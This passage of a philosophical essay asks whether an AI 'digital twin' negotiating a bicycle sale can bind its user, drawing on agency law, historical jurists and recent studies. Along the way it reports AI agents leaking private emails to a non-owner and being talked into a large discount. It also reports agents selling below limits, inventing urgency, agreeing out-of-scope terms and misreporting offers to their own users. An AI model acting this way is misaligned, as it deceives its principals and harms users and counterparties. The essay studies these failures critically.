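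According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), an agent acts with actual authority when she acts consistently with her reasonable understanding of what the principal wanted. That understanding can differ from what the principal had in mind. Suppose Dana had said "get three hundred or so for it" while privately hoping for at least $330. Priya could reasonably have thought $320 was fine. It seems fair, and not just legally convenient, for Dana to bear the cost of the misunderstanding, because she chose the words and Priya had to act on them while Dana was out of reach. But if Priya had watched Dana turn down $325 the day before, it would be much harder to call her understanding reasonable.

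Reinach distinguishes limits on an agent's power from instructions about how to use it. If Dana says "You may sell the bicycle, but not the trailer," she limits what Priya can promise. If she says "Try to find someone who'll look after it," she is expressing a preference, and a sale to a careless buyer still stands. A price floor could be meant either way, and the difference matters when an agent goes below it. In Case A, Priya sold at $20 above the floor, so Dana owes the bicycle on both readings.

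### Promises nobody else can make for you

A singer's manager can promise that the singer will perform in Leeds on 4 May, even though nobody else can give that performance. So an agent's promise doesn't have to be about something replaceable, like a bicycle. An agent could likewise promise Omar the cycling lessons in Case C if Dana had authorised it.

Reinach observes that the duties of friends and spouses can't pass to anybody else, because they come from the relationship itself. If Dana's closest friend is in hospital, Dana hasn't done her part by sending Priya to sit with him every day. This limits who can carry out a duty, but it doesn't rule out Priya promising, with Dana's permission, that Dana will visit on Sunday.

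Reinach is right that people can thank, request and advise in somebody else's name, but an apology seems to need the person's own regret about what they did. Priya can deliver Dana's apology by telling Omar that Dana is sorry she forgot their appointment. But suppose Dana has told Priya to apologise to anyone who seems annoyed with Dana, and Priya apologises to Omar for something Dana doesn't know she did. Dana hasn't apologised, because she hasn't recognised that she treated Omar badly, which is what he wanted from her. A minister can apologise for a state, perhaps because a state has no other way to apologise.

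Promises of friendship resemble apologies. If Dana tells a friend "I'll always be there for you", part of what she gives him is that she thought about him specifically and chose to say it. An assistant with general authority to reassure Dana's friends couldn't give him that. If he found out that the words came from the assistant, he would probably say that Dana had never promised him anything, which is a stronger complaint than that her promise was a poor one. But Omar can happily ride the bicycle home after learning that Dana was on a mountain when he bought it. So it helps to ask whether the other person would still have what he wanted from the promise if he learned that the principal knew nothing about it.

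### Marriage by proxy

The Catholic Church allows people to marry by proxy, so even a marriage vow can be made by someone else. Under canon 1105 of its 1983 Code of Canon Law, the absent person must give a mandate to marry one specific person, so the proxy has no say in the choice of spouse. The proxy must also carry out the mandate personally. If the absent person revokes the mandate before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid, even if the proxy and the other party don't know. For example, suppose a man working abroad revokes his mandate on Friday in a letter that arrives on Monday. If his proxy and the bride exchange vows in good faith on Saturday, the marriage is still invalid.

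The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in *On Promises*, a chapter of his 1625 book on the law of war and peace, distinguishes a messenger who delivers a promise from an agent who has the right to make one. If the principal changes his mind before the messenger delivers the promise, the revocation is valid even if the messenger hasn't heard about it. But if he has given an agent the right to promise, a revocation the agent doesn't know about is void, because he had left the decision to the agent.

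Suppose Dana decides at noon on Saturday, halfway up the mountain, that she wants to keep the bicycle. She can't reach Priya, who sells it to Omar at two o'clock. Under Grotius's rule for agents, Dana still owes Omar the bicycle. If Priya had only been reading out Dana's cards, Dana's decision at noon would have withdrawn the $320 offer in time.

The marriage proxy does more than a messenger, since he gives the vows in the absent man's name. But under canon law the marriage is invalid if the man has already withdrawn his consent, even if the proxy does not know. This is because the consent of the two people makes the marriage, and canon law holds that no human power can supply it for them. The proxy can express the man's consent, but he cannot replace it once the man has withdrawn it.

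A rule of church law doesn't show what anyone morally owes, but the reason for this one is also persuasive outside the Church. It would be terrible to be married to someone who had decided against it the day before the wedding. The man shouldn't owe the bride a marriage, though he may owe her a great deal for what he has put her through.

Very little of this applies to the bicycle. On Saturday morning Dana was happy to sell it for $300, and whether she still felt that way at two o'clock doesn't matter to Omar. She could have kept the decision by asking Priya only to collect offers. Instead, she gave Priya the power to sell by telling her she could, and a change of mind that she kept to herself didn't take it back. This answers the objection that a promise comes from the promiser's will and that Dana no longer wanted to sell by two o'clock.

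## Can software stand in for the human agent?

Suppose Dana goes hiking as before, but leaves the sale to her digital twin instead of Priya. The twin haggles with Omar in much the same words Priya used, and they settle on $320. When Priya made the deal, Dana owed Omar the bicycle. Whether she owes it now depends on which differences between Priya and software matter.

### What Priya brings to the job

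Priya agreed to sell the bicycle for Dana, and a twin can't agree to anything in the same sense. *AI Agents and the Law* treats this as a basic difference between software and a human agent, who accepts the principal's control. But the agent's consent seems to matter mainly between Dana and Priya. If Leow and Reinach are right that an agent's power doesn't depend on accepting the job, Omar's claim never depended on Priya's consent.

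Priya also owes Dana loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* imagines a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty. The worry is realistic, since *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. But suppose Priya had turned down $340 from a stranger because she wanted Omar to have the bicycle, without Omar knowing. Dana could be angry with Priya but should still hand over the bicycle. Disloyalty is a reason to choose agents carefully, but it doesn't usually cancel what they promised to an innocent buyer.

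If Priya oversteps, she is accountable, and the law can make her repay what she overspends. A twin can't pay anything. Cheong and colleagues add that it has no reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. When a twin goes wrong, the loss therefore falls on Dana, Omar or the company that supplied it. This problem doesn't arise in Case A, because the twin kept to its instructions.

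Priya also understands what a promise is, and that is harder to dismiss. On the power model, she commits Dana by telling Omar something she means to be binding. If she mumbled "it's yours for three-twenty" in her sleep, Dana would owe nothing. A parrot that has learned to say "sold" can't sell a lamp for $5 at a yard sale, but a ten-year-old looking after the sale for her mother can, because she knows what selling is.

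A twin is much more capable than the parrot. It can explain what a promise is, keep track of offers and refuse low ones. Philosophers of mind have not settled whether it intends anything in the sense that promising requires. Ideally, Dana's obligation to Omar wouldn't depend on the answer.

### The twin as a tool

If the twin is only a tool, like a pen, then its words are Dana's and its own understanding is irrelevant. American commercial law treats software roughly this way. Every state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' model statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. The drafters answer the objection that nobody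 intended such a contract by saying that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

They had fairly simple machines in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when the information it receives falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order on the same basis. The order can reasonably be said to express the carmaker's intention, since somebody there decided what the computer should buy and when. Dana could similarly tell her twin to accept the first offer of $320 or more. When Omar offers $320, the twin's "yes" only carries out her decision, much as Priya would have done by reading out Dana's cards.

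Section 14 is also narrower than it sounds. It provides that a contract *may* be formed this way, which removes one objection, but it leaves everything else, including mistakes, to ordinary contract law. The Act covers only people who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Its drafters expected programs to operate within preset limits, and suggested that courts might read the definition of an electronic agent differently if programs came to act "autonomously, and not just automatically".

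The drafters also say that a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. That is true, but being responsible for a result is different from having promised it. If Dana's lawnmower throws a stone through Omar's window, she should pay for the window, even though she hasn't promised him anything.

The same distinction matters in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy excluded requests made after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable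 for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and didn't hold it to a promise, so the decision supports the tool view less clearly than it seems to. Negligent misrepresentation means that the airline carelessly gave Moffatt wrong information and he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal awarded him $650.88, the difference between what he paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Keeping a promise would have cost Air Canada about the same, so the amount doesn't show the difference in reasoning. Dana's case shows it more clearly. If she set up her twin with great care, the tribunal's finding of carelessness wouldn't apply to her, but she would still have to keep her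 promises, if she has made any.

The tool view becomes less convincing as the twin decides more. In Case A the twin chose the price of $320, but that fits Dana's intention to sell for at least $300. In Case C it added a year of cycling lessons, which didn't follow from anything Dana had decided. She intended to use the twin, but a person can use a tool without intending everything it produces.

If a Reddit post retold in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* is accurate, a customer spent an hour persuading a British shop owner's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it until it reached 80%. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the owner cancelled it and refunded the deposit. It would be strange to call that discount the owner's own offer, when the customer had done so much more than the owner to bring it about. Hinojosa does think that businesses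 should generally stand behind their chatbots, but bases this on how a business presents its chatbot to customers, which is the business's own conduct.

By contrast, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a company founder who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. He may have felt that he had to, or thought it was good business.

### The twin as an agent

If a twin has discretion, perhaps Priya is the better comparison after all. *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?* points out that programs can do things their makers and users didn't anticipate. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra introduces the theory of legal agency for software that he and Laurence White set out in a book. Their theory is meant to work whether or not the law treats the software as a person. Chopra argues elsewhere that explaining the contracts programs make doesn't require legal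 personhood. On this view, a twin could have authority to commit Dana without being able to own a house or defend a lawsuit.

Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, calls such programs "constructive agents", meaning that the law should treat them as agents when forming contracts. The company using the program can then count as having authorised the contract, or as having ratified it by accepting it later. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs, Scholz discusses firms whose algorithms devise strategies for trading financial products. The firms use these algorithms because they find trades that no human analyst would have thought of.

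Morally, too, a firm that wanted trades nobody would think of can't reasonably refuse the bad ones because nobody thought of them. Dana similarly wanted a sale she didn't have to attend to, so it would be odd for her to complain that she hadn't attended to it. But this argument covers only the kind of result each wanted. If a trading algorithm offered to sell the firm's office furniture, the firm could fairly say it hadn't been looking for that kind of deal. Scholz also limits the claim in the post to dealings between businesses, which can usually test their software and absorb a loss more easily than Dana can.

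Other writers use agency law without claiming that software falls under it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors", yet uses agency law only to analyse the problems they cause. In *AI Agents and the Law* and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl draw on agency law for a list of harms that engineers should prevent, but they think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent. They say a tool adds to what a person can do, while an agent extends the person's legal personality. For example, a calculator can help Dana choose a price, but Priya, as her agent, can change what Dana legally owes.

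The agency view handles discretion better than the tool view because authority has limits. It allows that Dana authorised the $320 and not the lessons, whereas on a strict tool view everything the twin writes is hers. But the agency view requires the twin to be capable of using Dana's authority, and the earlier doubt about understanding applies here too. A court can avoid that doubt by treating the twin *as if* it were an agent, which is what "constructive" means, but this can't settle a moral question. Murphy's objection to natural powers also applies again, since a twin that could promise for Dana would be useful, but that doesn't show that it can.

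### Why the comparison may mislead

The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, rejects the comparison in a comment to section 1.04. As Kolt quotes it, a program can't be an agent, and "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This is the tool view again, though "at present" leaves room for that to change. Kolt observes that the comment cites only one article and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed. Drawing on Chopra and White, he suggests a compromise in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

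The law professor Simon Chesterman thinks that agency law stops helping at that point. Principals aren't liable for what their agents do beyond their authority, he argues, and the hardest cases will be those in which an AI system acts beyond its user's control. A lawyer who has to decide who pays will see this as a gap, but it is less troubling for the moral question. If the twin does something far outside what Dana allowed, she may have promised nothing, even if she ought to help Omar in some other way.

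Cheong and colleagues have a more basic objection. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but several parties shape what an AI agent does. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a developer adds instructions before the user says what she wants. Dana can't see or change most of this. Outsiders can also interfere by putting instructions into text that the agent reads. Cheong and colleagues describe AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing private data after someone who wasn't the owner called the request urgent. People can talk Priya into things too, but a buyer can't replace Dana's instructions to her by hiding new ones in a message.

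Perhaps the company that runs the twin is the real agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is then the author's agent, and it can accept the job and pay for its mistakes. Dana's twin might likewise be a tool of the company she hired to sell her bicycle. But nobody at the company knew about the bicycle either, so this only moves the problem from Dana to the company. The paper also notes that providers often use their terms of service to limit what customers can claim from them.

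Most of these objections are about protecting the user from the software. They give Dana good reasons not to trust a twin with anything valuable, but they don't show that Omar has no claim once she has. They do show that she can't owe him the bicycle *just because* she would have owed it if Priya had said the same words.

### Promising to honour a procedure

Two sisters both want their grandmother's clock, and they agree to toss a coin for it. The coin comes up tails, and the sister who called heads must let the other have the clock because she agreed to accept the result. She is bound even though the coin can't consent, be loyal to either sister, understand promises or pay compensation.

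Sealed bids work the same way. A woman announces that she'll sell a painting to whoever submits the highest bid by Friday. The highest bid is $410, from a neighbour she dislikes. She owes him the painting at that price, even though neither she nor anyone acting for her chose the price or the buyer.

A twin can also be treated as a procedure for setting a price. If Dana has promised Omar that she will honour the price her twin produces, the twin only has to produce a number. It doesn't have to be her agent, and its words don't have to count as hers, so the argument holds whatever the twin does or doesn't understand. This gives it a considerable advantage over the tool view and the agency view.

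But the argument depends entirely on the promise. If the sisters hadn't agreed to toss for the clock, a coin falling off the table wouldn't decide who gets it. So it matters whether switching on a twin amounts to such an agreement.

Section 14 allows a person to form a contract with somebody else's machine by doing something that she is free to refuse and that she knows or has reason to know will make the machine complete the transaction. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of a website that opens with a notice limiting visitors to personal use of its information. A visitor who clicks "agree" has accepted the limit, but one who gets in without identifying herself or showing agreement to anything may have no legal relationship with the owner.

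Switching on the twin is like the visitor's click in some ways. Nobody forced Dana to do it, and if she has understood the settings, she knows that the twin can close a sale. But unlike the click, which reaches the owner of the website, Dana's tap on her phone reaches only her own software, so Omar learns nothing from it by itself. However well she understood what the twin might do, switching it on is therefore not yet a promise to him.

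Dana also has to tell Omar something, and her wording affects whether the twin can commit her to a sale. If she writes "My twin answers messages about the bike", Omar can't tell whether the twin can sell it. If she writes "Agree a price with my twin and come and collect it", he knows that it can, and she is committed to the price they agree. If she writes "You can discuss prices with my twin, but I confirm every sale", he knows there is no deal until she confirms it.

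A marketplace could make this easier by requiring everyone who switches on a selling twin to first accept a rule that the twin's deals are final, and by showing buyers the rule. Switching on a twin would then be like entering a painting in a sealed-bid sale. This would also work when Omar sends his own AI agent, since both users would have accepted the same rule before the bargaining began. The volunteers in Project Deal were in roughly this position. But the user has to have noticed the rule. "Reason to know" may be enough for a contract, but it is doubtful that someone gives her word by scrolling past a clause in a long agreement.

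The sisters knew the coin had only two possible results, whereas a twin can write almost anything. This is a reason to read Dana's promise narrowly, so that a promise about the price doesn't cover cycling lessons.

Dana's promise doesn't cover a rigged result either, just as the neighbours needn't accept a ruling from an arbitrator who took a bribe. She wouldn't have to honour a price that Omar got by hiding an instruction in his message telling the twin to ignore her limits. But she can't complain that Omar bargained well, because she set up the twin to haggle. The customer who spent an hour on the British shop's chatbot has no claim to the 80% under this argument, whether that hour was spent bargaining or cheating. The owner had given the chatbot no authority to offer discounts and, as far as the story goes, hadn't told customers that it could set prices.

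### The sale at $320

In Case A, Omar knows he is bargaining with Dana's twin, and $320 is within her limit. If her listing told buyers to agree on a price with the twin, she owes him the bicycle. He doesn't need to show that the twin acted as her agent.

If the listing said only that the twin answers questions, Dana hasn't promised to honour the prices it agrees to. A defender of the tool view could still say that the sale was Dana's own act, because she had told the twin to sell at $300 or more. But she told only the twin, so all Omar has is a promise he never saw.

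The hardest case is probably also the most common. Dana writes nothing about the twin, but she connects it to her listing, where it appears under a button marked "Make an offer". She chose to put the button there, so it is some evidence of what she intends. But a person can normally refuse an offer, and Omar can't tell from the button whether the twin's acceptance is final or Dana will review it later. Until people share an understanding of what such buttons mean, he would be wise to ask her before he hires the van.

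## Does it matter how well the twin represents the user?

Suppose Dana's listing promised nothing about her twin. She comes home from her hike, reads its messages to Omar and finds that she would have written the same things, from the opening price and the joke about the saddle to the final price of $320. It would seem odd for her to refuse the sale because the twin wrote the messages.

### The argument from likeness

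A defender of twins can argue that Dana has no grounds for complaint if she is held to the deal her twin made. We normally wait for someone's agreement before holding them to a deal because we want to respect their judgement about it. If the twin agreed to exactly what Dana would have agreed to, the deal already respects her judgement, and waiting for her would only have delayed the sale. If she refuses now, she has presumably changed her mind or had a better offer since, and neither would have released her if she had made the deal herself.

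Some researchers already use a standard like this for AI representatives. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where AI agents take part in public discussions for their users. It cites earlier work that defines faithful representation as reaching the same collective outcome the person would have reached.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered a similar argument in 1973. Rawls had defended his principles of justice partly on the grounds that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of a real one. He imagined an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

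The same is true of the bicycle. Suppose there is no twin, and Omar writes an email offering Dana $320 but forgets to send it. She would have accepted, but by the time he notices, she has decided to keep the bicycle, and she owes him nothing. A twin that resembles Dana may give us good evidence of what she would have agreed to, but as the email case shows, she isn't obliged to sell just because she would have agreed.

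The argument from likeness therefore goes wrong in its comparison between Dana's refusal and backing out of a deal she made herself, because a change of mind comes too late only if she was already bound. Even if she has no complaint about the terms, Omar still needs a reason why she owes him the bicycle. Likeness isn't necessary for an obligation either, since Priya could bind Dana while misjudging Dana's taste in buyers.

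Dworkin did think that hypothetical agreement could draw attention to a good argument. In his other example, poker players find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One suggests throwing in the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. We might tell him that he would have accepted a rule requiring this before the game. But that only draws attention to the rule's fairness, which is the real reason to follow it. Similarly, suppose the twin and Omar never discussed when he would pay, but Omar and the user would both have agreed to payment on collection. Their hypothetical agreement suggests a fair way to fill the gap, but only if something else has already made the sale binding.

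Likeness can help in other ways too. If Dana has watched the twin practise on a few invented buyers, she has a better idea of what she is letting it do, so a promise to honour its prices is easier to take seriously. She is also less likely to find that it has agreed to a term she would never have imagined.

A good model of Dana could be evidence of what she authorised. Suppose she told the twin to get "three hundred or so" and later disagrees with Omar about whether $285 counts. Her past messages might show how loosely she uses such phrases, and a twin fitted to those messages might predict her meaning well. But the prediction would only help interpret an instruction she gave. If she had only asked the twin to answer questions about the bicycle, its accuracy in predicting her price wouldn't give it permission to sell.

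### What Dana would say and what she would endorse

There may also be more than one answer to what Dana would have agreed to. Suppose she hates disappointing people. If Omar had told her in person about cycling to his new job, she would have sold him the bicycle for $280 and been annoyed with herself afterwards. She knows this, so she set a floor of $300 and left the haggling to a twin. A twin that copied her behaviour perfectly would accept $280, while one that followed her considered view would insist on at least $300.

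In this case, the more accurate copy would break Dana's instruction. If she had given in herself, she would owe Omar the bicycle at $280, because she would have made the promise, however weakly. But she told the twin not to go that low, and correctly predicting that she would have ignored her own rule doesn't give the twin permission to ignore it.

The twin should not do something merely because Dana would endorse it on reflection. If she thought about it carefully, she might decide to give the bicycle to her nephew, but a twin that gave it to him would be acting on a decision she has never made. Dworkin's reply applies here too, since what she would endorse on reflection is as hypothetical as what she would have said in the hallway.

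How well a twin represents its user also depends on when its training data was written. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, ask which version of a person a twin should reflect, because people's preferences change while a trained model stays the same. If Dana's twin was trained mostly on messages she wrote when she was short of money, it might sell for less than she would like now. She can correct that with one new instruction, whereas adding more of her old messages could make it worse.

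### How accurate are twins?

The best-known attempt to simulate particular people is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer held two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults, and a language model then answered questions as each of them. The model matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% figure became famous, but it is not the share of answers the model got right.

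The November 2026 version gives the plain percentages, and compares several kinds of information about the person.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model given the person's answers to other surveys | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both surveys and interview | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model also trained on other participants' data | 75.2% |
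| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People changed about a fifth of their answers when asked again, so no twin could match them perfectly, and what Dana "would have said" depends partly on the day. Measured the same way as the 85% figure, the model that uses both surveys and interviews now scores about 92%.

However, Park and colleagues also had participants make economic choices with real money at stake, which is closer to bargaining. Interview and survey data didn't improve the model's predictions of those choices. The simulated people remained more rational in economic games than the real ones. A twin might therefore predict Dana's opinions on taxes well and still predict poorly what she would accept for a bicycle.

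A larger test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered over 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748 on average, equivalent to missing by about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. With only demographic facts it scored 0.746, which was not statistically different from the full twin's score.

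The extra information did help the model tell people apart, but the average correlation between twins' and people's answers was still weak, at about 0.20 compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. The twins' answers also varied too little, and on average they were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they were copying. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but performance stayed modest at best.

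This creates another problem for the argument from likeness. Dana's twin might agree to $320 because most sellers would, and Dana might happen to be like most sellers. Annoni and colleagues think a real twin would have to get the right answer for the right reason. In their example, a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit might guess that he liked photography from the fact that many people of his background do, and not from his trips to photograph Venice. In a sale, the reason that matters is Dana's instruction. If the twin would have sold at $320 whatever she had told it, the fact that it got her answer right is little evidence that it was following her.

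Two 2026 papers suggest that this difficulty hasn't gone away. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* used people's writing to predict their answers to personality questionnaires. Models often achieved a low average error by staying close to what people in general say, and only a few combinations of model and trait gave convincing signs that the predictions reflected the individual. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, predict people's exact answers about products, with neither the people nor the products seen in training. Given a person's full survey, it was right about 56% to 57% of the time. A method that learned which parts of the survey to use raised this to about 62% to 63%.

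More data about Dana may therefore help less than data about what she wants from this sale. On the platform that Low and colleagues studied, agents that wrote opinions from a general profile of the user sounded alike, and in one discussion 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic, but there were only 33 of these, and variety is an indirect sign of accuracy. If the same holds for sales, ten minutes of questions about the bicycle would help the twin represent Dana better than ten years of her emails. She would also use that conversation to say what the twin may agree to.

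### Whether AI delegates keep to their limits

Dana doesn't need a twin that shares her opinions if it reliably refuses to sell below $300. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests this more directly with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, rents and second-hand sales. The user gives the agent two limits. Dana might let hers accept $320 or more without asking, but require it to check with her between $300 and $320 and never go below $300. The other side follows a script, so every model faces the same opponent. In some negotiations the opponent applies pressure, for example by inventing a deadline, and in some the user raises the minimum partway through.

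Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, through 1,435 negotiations each. Of the agreements they reached, 48% broke at least one duty to the user. Many of these breaches don't concern Omar. The most common failure for most models was telling the other side the user's limit. If the twin reveals that Dana would take $300, Omar will probably offer $300. Dana loses $20, but she had allowed that price.

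Sales below the limit were rarer. They occurred in at most 6% of negotiations for 15 of the 17 models, and in 13% and 26% for the two smallest. In between 2% and 23% of negotiations, the twin took a step that needed the user's approval without getting it, such as closing at $310 or sharing a protected document. Twins had more trouble when instructions changed. Of the agreements reached after the user tightened the limit, 13% met only the old one. If Dana raised her floor to $330 during the haggling, a twin with this fault might still sell at $320.

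Ordinary software can prevent some of this. In a test on one model, a simple program that checked binding steps before they went through prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It didn't stop the model from revealing secrets, because it didn't read the messages. Such a check would work well for Dana's price floor, but if it looked only at the price, it would let the cycling lessons through.

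An agent can also fail after it has reached an agreement. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited stock of resources. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then separately submitted their purchases. If their combined purchases exceeded the stock, neither got anything. A language model judged the transcripts of 2,880 rounds and found that agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of them, and in 41.7% of the rounds in which they overspent. Some agents proposed a split and then calculated a new one without referring to the first. Letting the agents see each other's goals barely reduced the problem.

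The judge agreed only moderately with human readers, and some of the agents may have broken their agreements for gain, so these rates are rough. They still show that a twin can agree to one thing and do another. Suppose Dana's twin agrees on $320 with Omar and then enters $350 in the marketplace's payment form. If Dana promised to honour the price that buyers agreed with her twin in conversation, she owes him the bicycle at $320, and the $350 entry is a mistake for her to correct.

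Liu didn't test the leading companies' closed models, and Yao and colleagues left out flagship models. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, used more recent commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 11,200 simulated negotiations. They counted proposing or accepting a term outside the scope of the negotiation as misbehaviour. One agent offered to lower its user's hourly rate in return for guaranteed future work, which wasn't up for negotiation. This is much like the cycling lessons in Case C.

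When the user was available to consult, misbehaviour towards the other side roughly doubled. This included false statements and made-up urgency as well as out-of-scope terms. In 14.3% of games, agents also misbehaved towards their own users. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. A user who approves a sale after a report like that has approved a different deal from the one actually offered. The users were simulated, and both sides always ran on the same model, so the rates may differ in real sales. None of these three tests covers the strongest models available in late 2026, which may keep to their limits better. But a newer model isn't by itself good evidence that a twin will stay within its instructions.

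### Should we call them twins at all?

Annoni and colleagues think the word "twin" is too strong. The least demanding reading requires only that a twin produce what the person might plausibly have said. A stricter reading also requires access to the memories and experiences behind what the person says, and consistency across the different parts of their life. The strictest adds something like the person's conscious experience. They argue that current systems don't meet even the least demanding standard, citing an experiment in which readers could usually tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a model trained on his writings. That model was a version of GPT-3, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems, but the accuracy studies support the same conclusion.

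Calling the product a "twin" could affect what Dana has agreed to. If a company tells her that its product is her twin, she may reasonably think it will accept only deals that she would accept. She then understands her position less well than someone who switches on a "sales bot". But an inaccurate label doesn't cancel a promise she made knowingly. Someone who agrees to sell by sealed bid must honour the highest bid, even though the bidding process doesn't resemble her at all.

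Andersson and Elmqvist, who would rule out twins that commit their users, worry mainly that other people can't learn when to trust a twin. Someone who uses a weather app finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, so they gradually learn when to doubt it. But a colleague who asks your twin for your opinion usually can't check the answer, because you are away.

This is a strong argument against letting a twin speak for someone on matters of opinion or friendship. It is a weaker argument against letting a twin sell a bicycle, because Omar finds out whether Dana stands by the price when he arrives to collect the bicycle, and a marketplace could count how often sellers dispute their twins' deals. Andersson and Elmqvist also suggest that a twin should show where its claims come from by pointing to something the person wrote. If the twin could show Omar the sentence in which Dana said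 it may sell the bicycle, he would have to guess much less.

Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, treat digital duplicates as tools for particular contexts and weigh the possible harm in each. That seems more sensible than a single rule for every twin. A twin is much better suited to negotiating a sale with a clear minimum price and an easy way to confirm it than to promising that its user will look after somebody's children.

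### What error rates mean for Dana and Omar

Suppose Dana reads that her twin sells below its limit in 2 out of every 100 negotiations, and switches it on anyway. She could have asked to confirm every sale but preferred not to be bothered. She has accepted some risk, which is a reason for her to bear part of the cost if the twin makes a mistake. But as with the stone from her lawnmower, having to pay for an accident doesn't mean she promised anything. If Dana has also told buyers she will honour the twin's prices, knowing the error rate makes it harder for her to say she couldn't have foreseen a bad price.

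Omar also has less reason to rely on the deal because of this figure. At 2% the difference is small, and he would probably take a similar chance with a human seller's friend, but at 25% he should check with Dana before he pays for a van.

An average error rate can also mislead a buyer about an unusual deal. Suppose twins make 1,000 sales, only ten of which include a personal service such as lessons, and eight of those ten are mistakes. Such mistakes affect fewer than 1% of sales, but a buyer who is offered lessons should think the offer is probably a mistake.

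Dana can also find out the rate more easily than Omar can. She chose the product and can look up how it performs before she lists the bicycle. The models that Liu tested sold below the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, and Omar usually doesn't know which model he is bargaining with. Unless Dana or the marketplace tells him, he can't know where her twin falls in that range.

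## Is the user bound when the twin breaks an instruction the other side could not see?

In Case B, Dana's twin agrees to sell her bicycle to Omar for $260, although she had told it not to go below $300. Omar had no way to discover the limit. If Dana has to sell, she gets $40 less than her minimum. If she doesn't, Omar loses a bargain because of an instruction that only the twin received.

People were already arguing about cases like this in the seventeenth century, although their examples involved ambassadors and ships' captains.

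### Hobbes and Grotius on secret instructions

Hobbes would side with Dana. He thinks a principal is bound only within the authority she gave, and that a buyer who doesn't know the limits of that authority deals with the agent "at his own peril". In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he adds that a buyer who asks for proof of the authority and gets none isn't bound by the deal either. If the buyer knew from the start that he would get only the agent's word, the agreement is valid, but the agent must keep it rather than the principal.

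Under that last rule, nobody owes Omar a bicycle if he relied only on the twin's word. The twin has no bicycle to deliver, and Hobbes denies that inanimate things can be authors.

Grotius had reached a different conclusion in 1625. Suppose a king gives his ambassador a public letter with full powers to negotiate a border and privately orders him to keep a certain fortress, but the ambassador gives it away. Grotius held that the king must accept this because he had willed two separate things. He obliged himself through the letter to stand by whatever the ambassador agreed in business of that kind, and he obliged the ambassador through the private order to follow his wishes. The ambassador has wronged the king by disobeying, but the other country had no part in the private order, and its claim comes from the letter.

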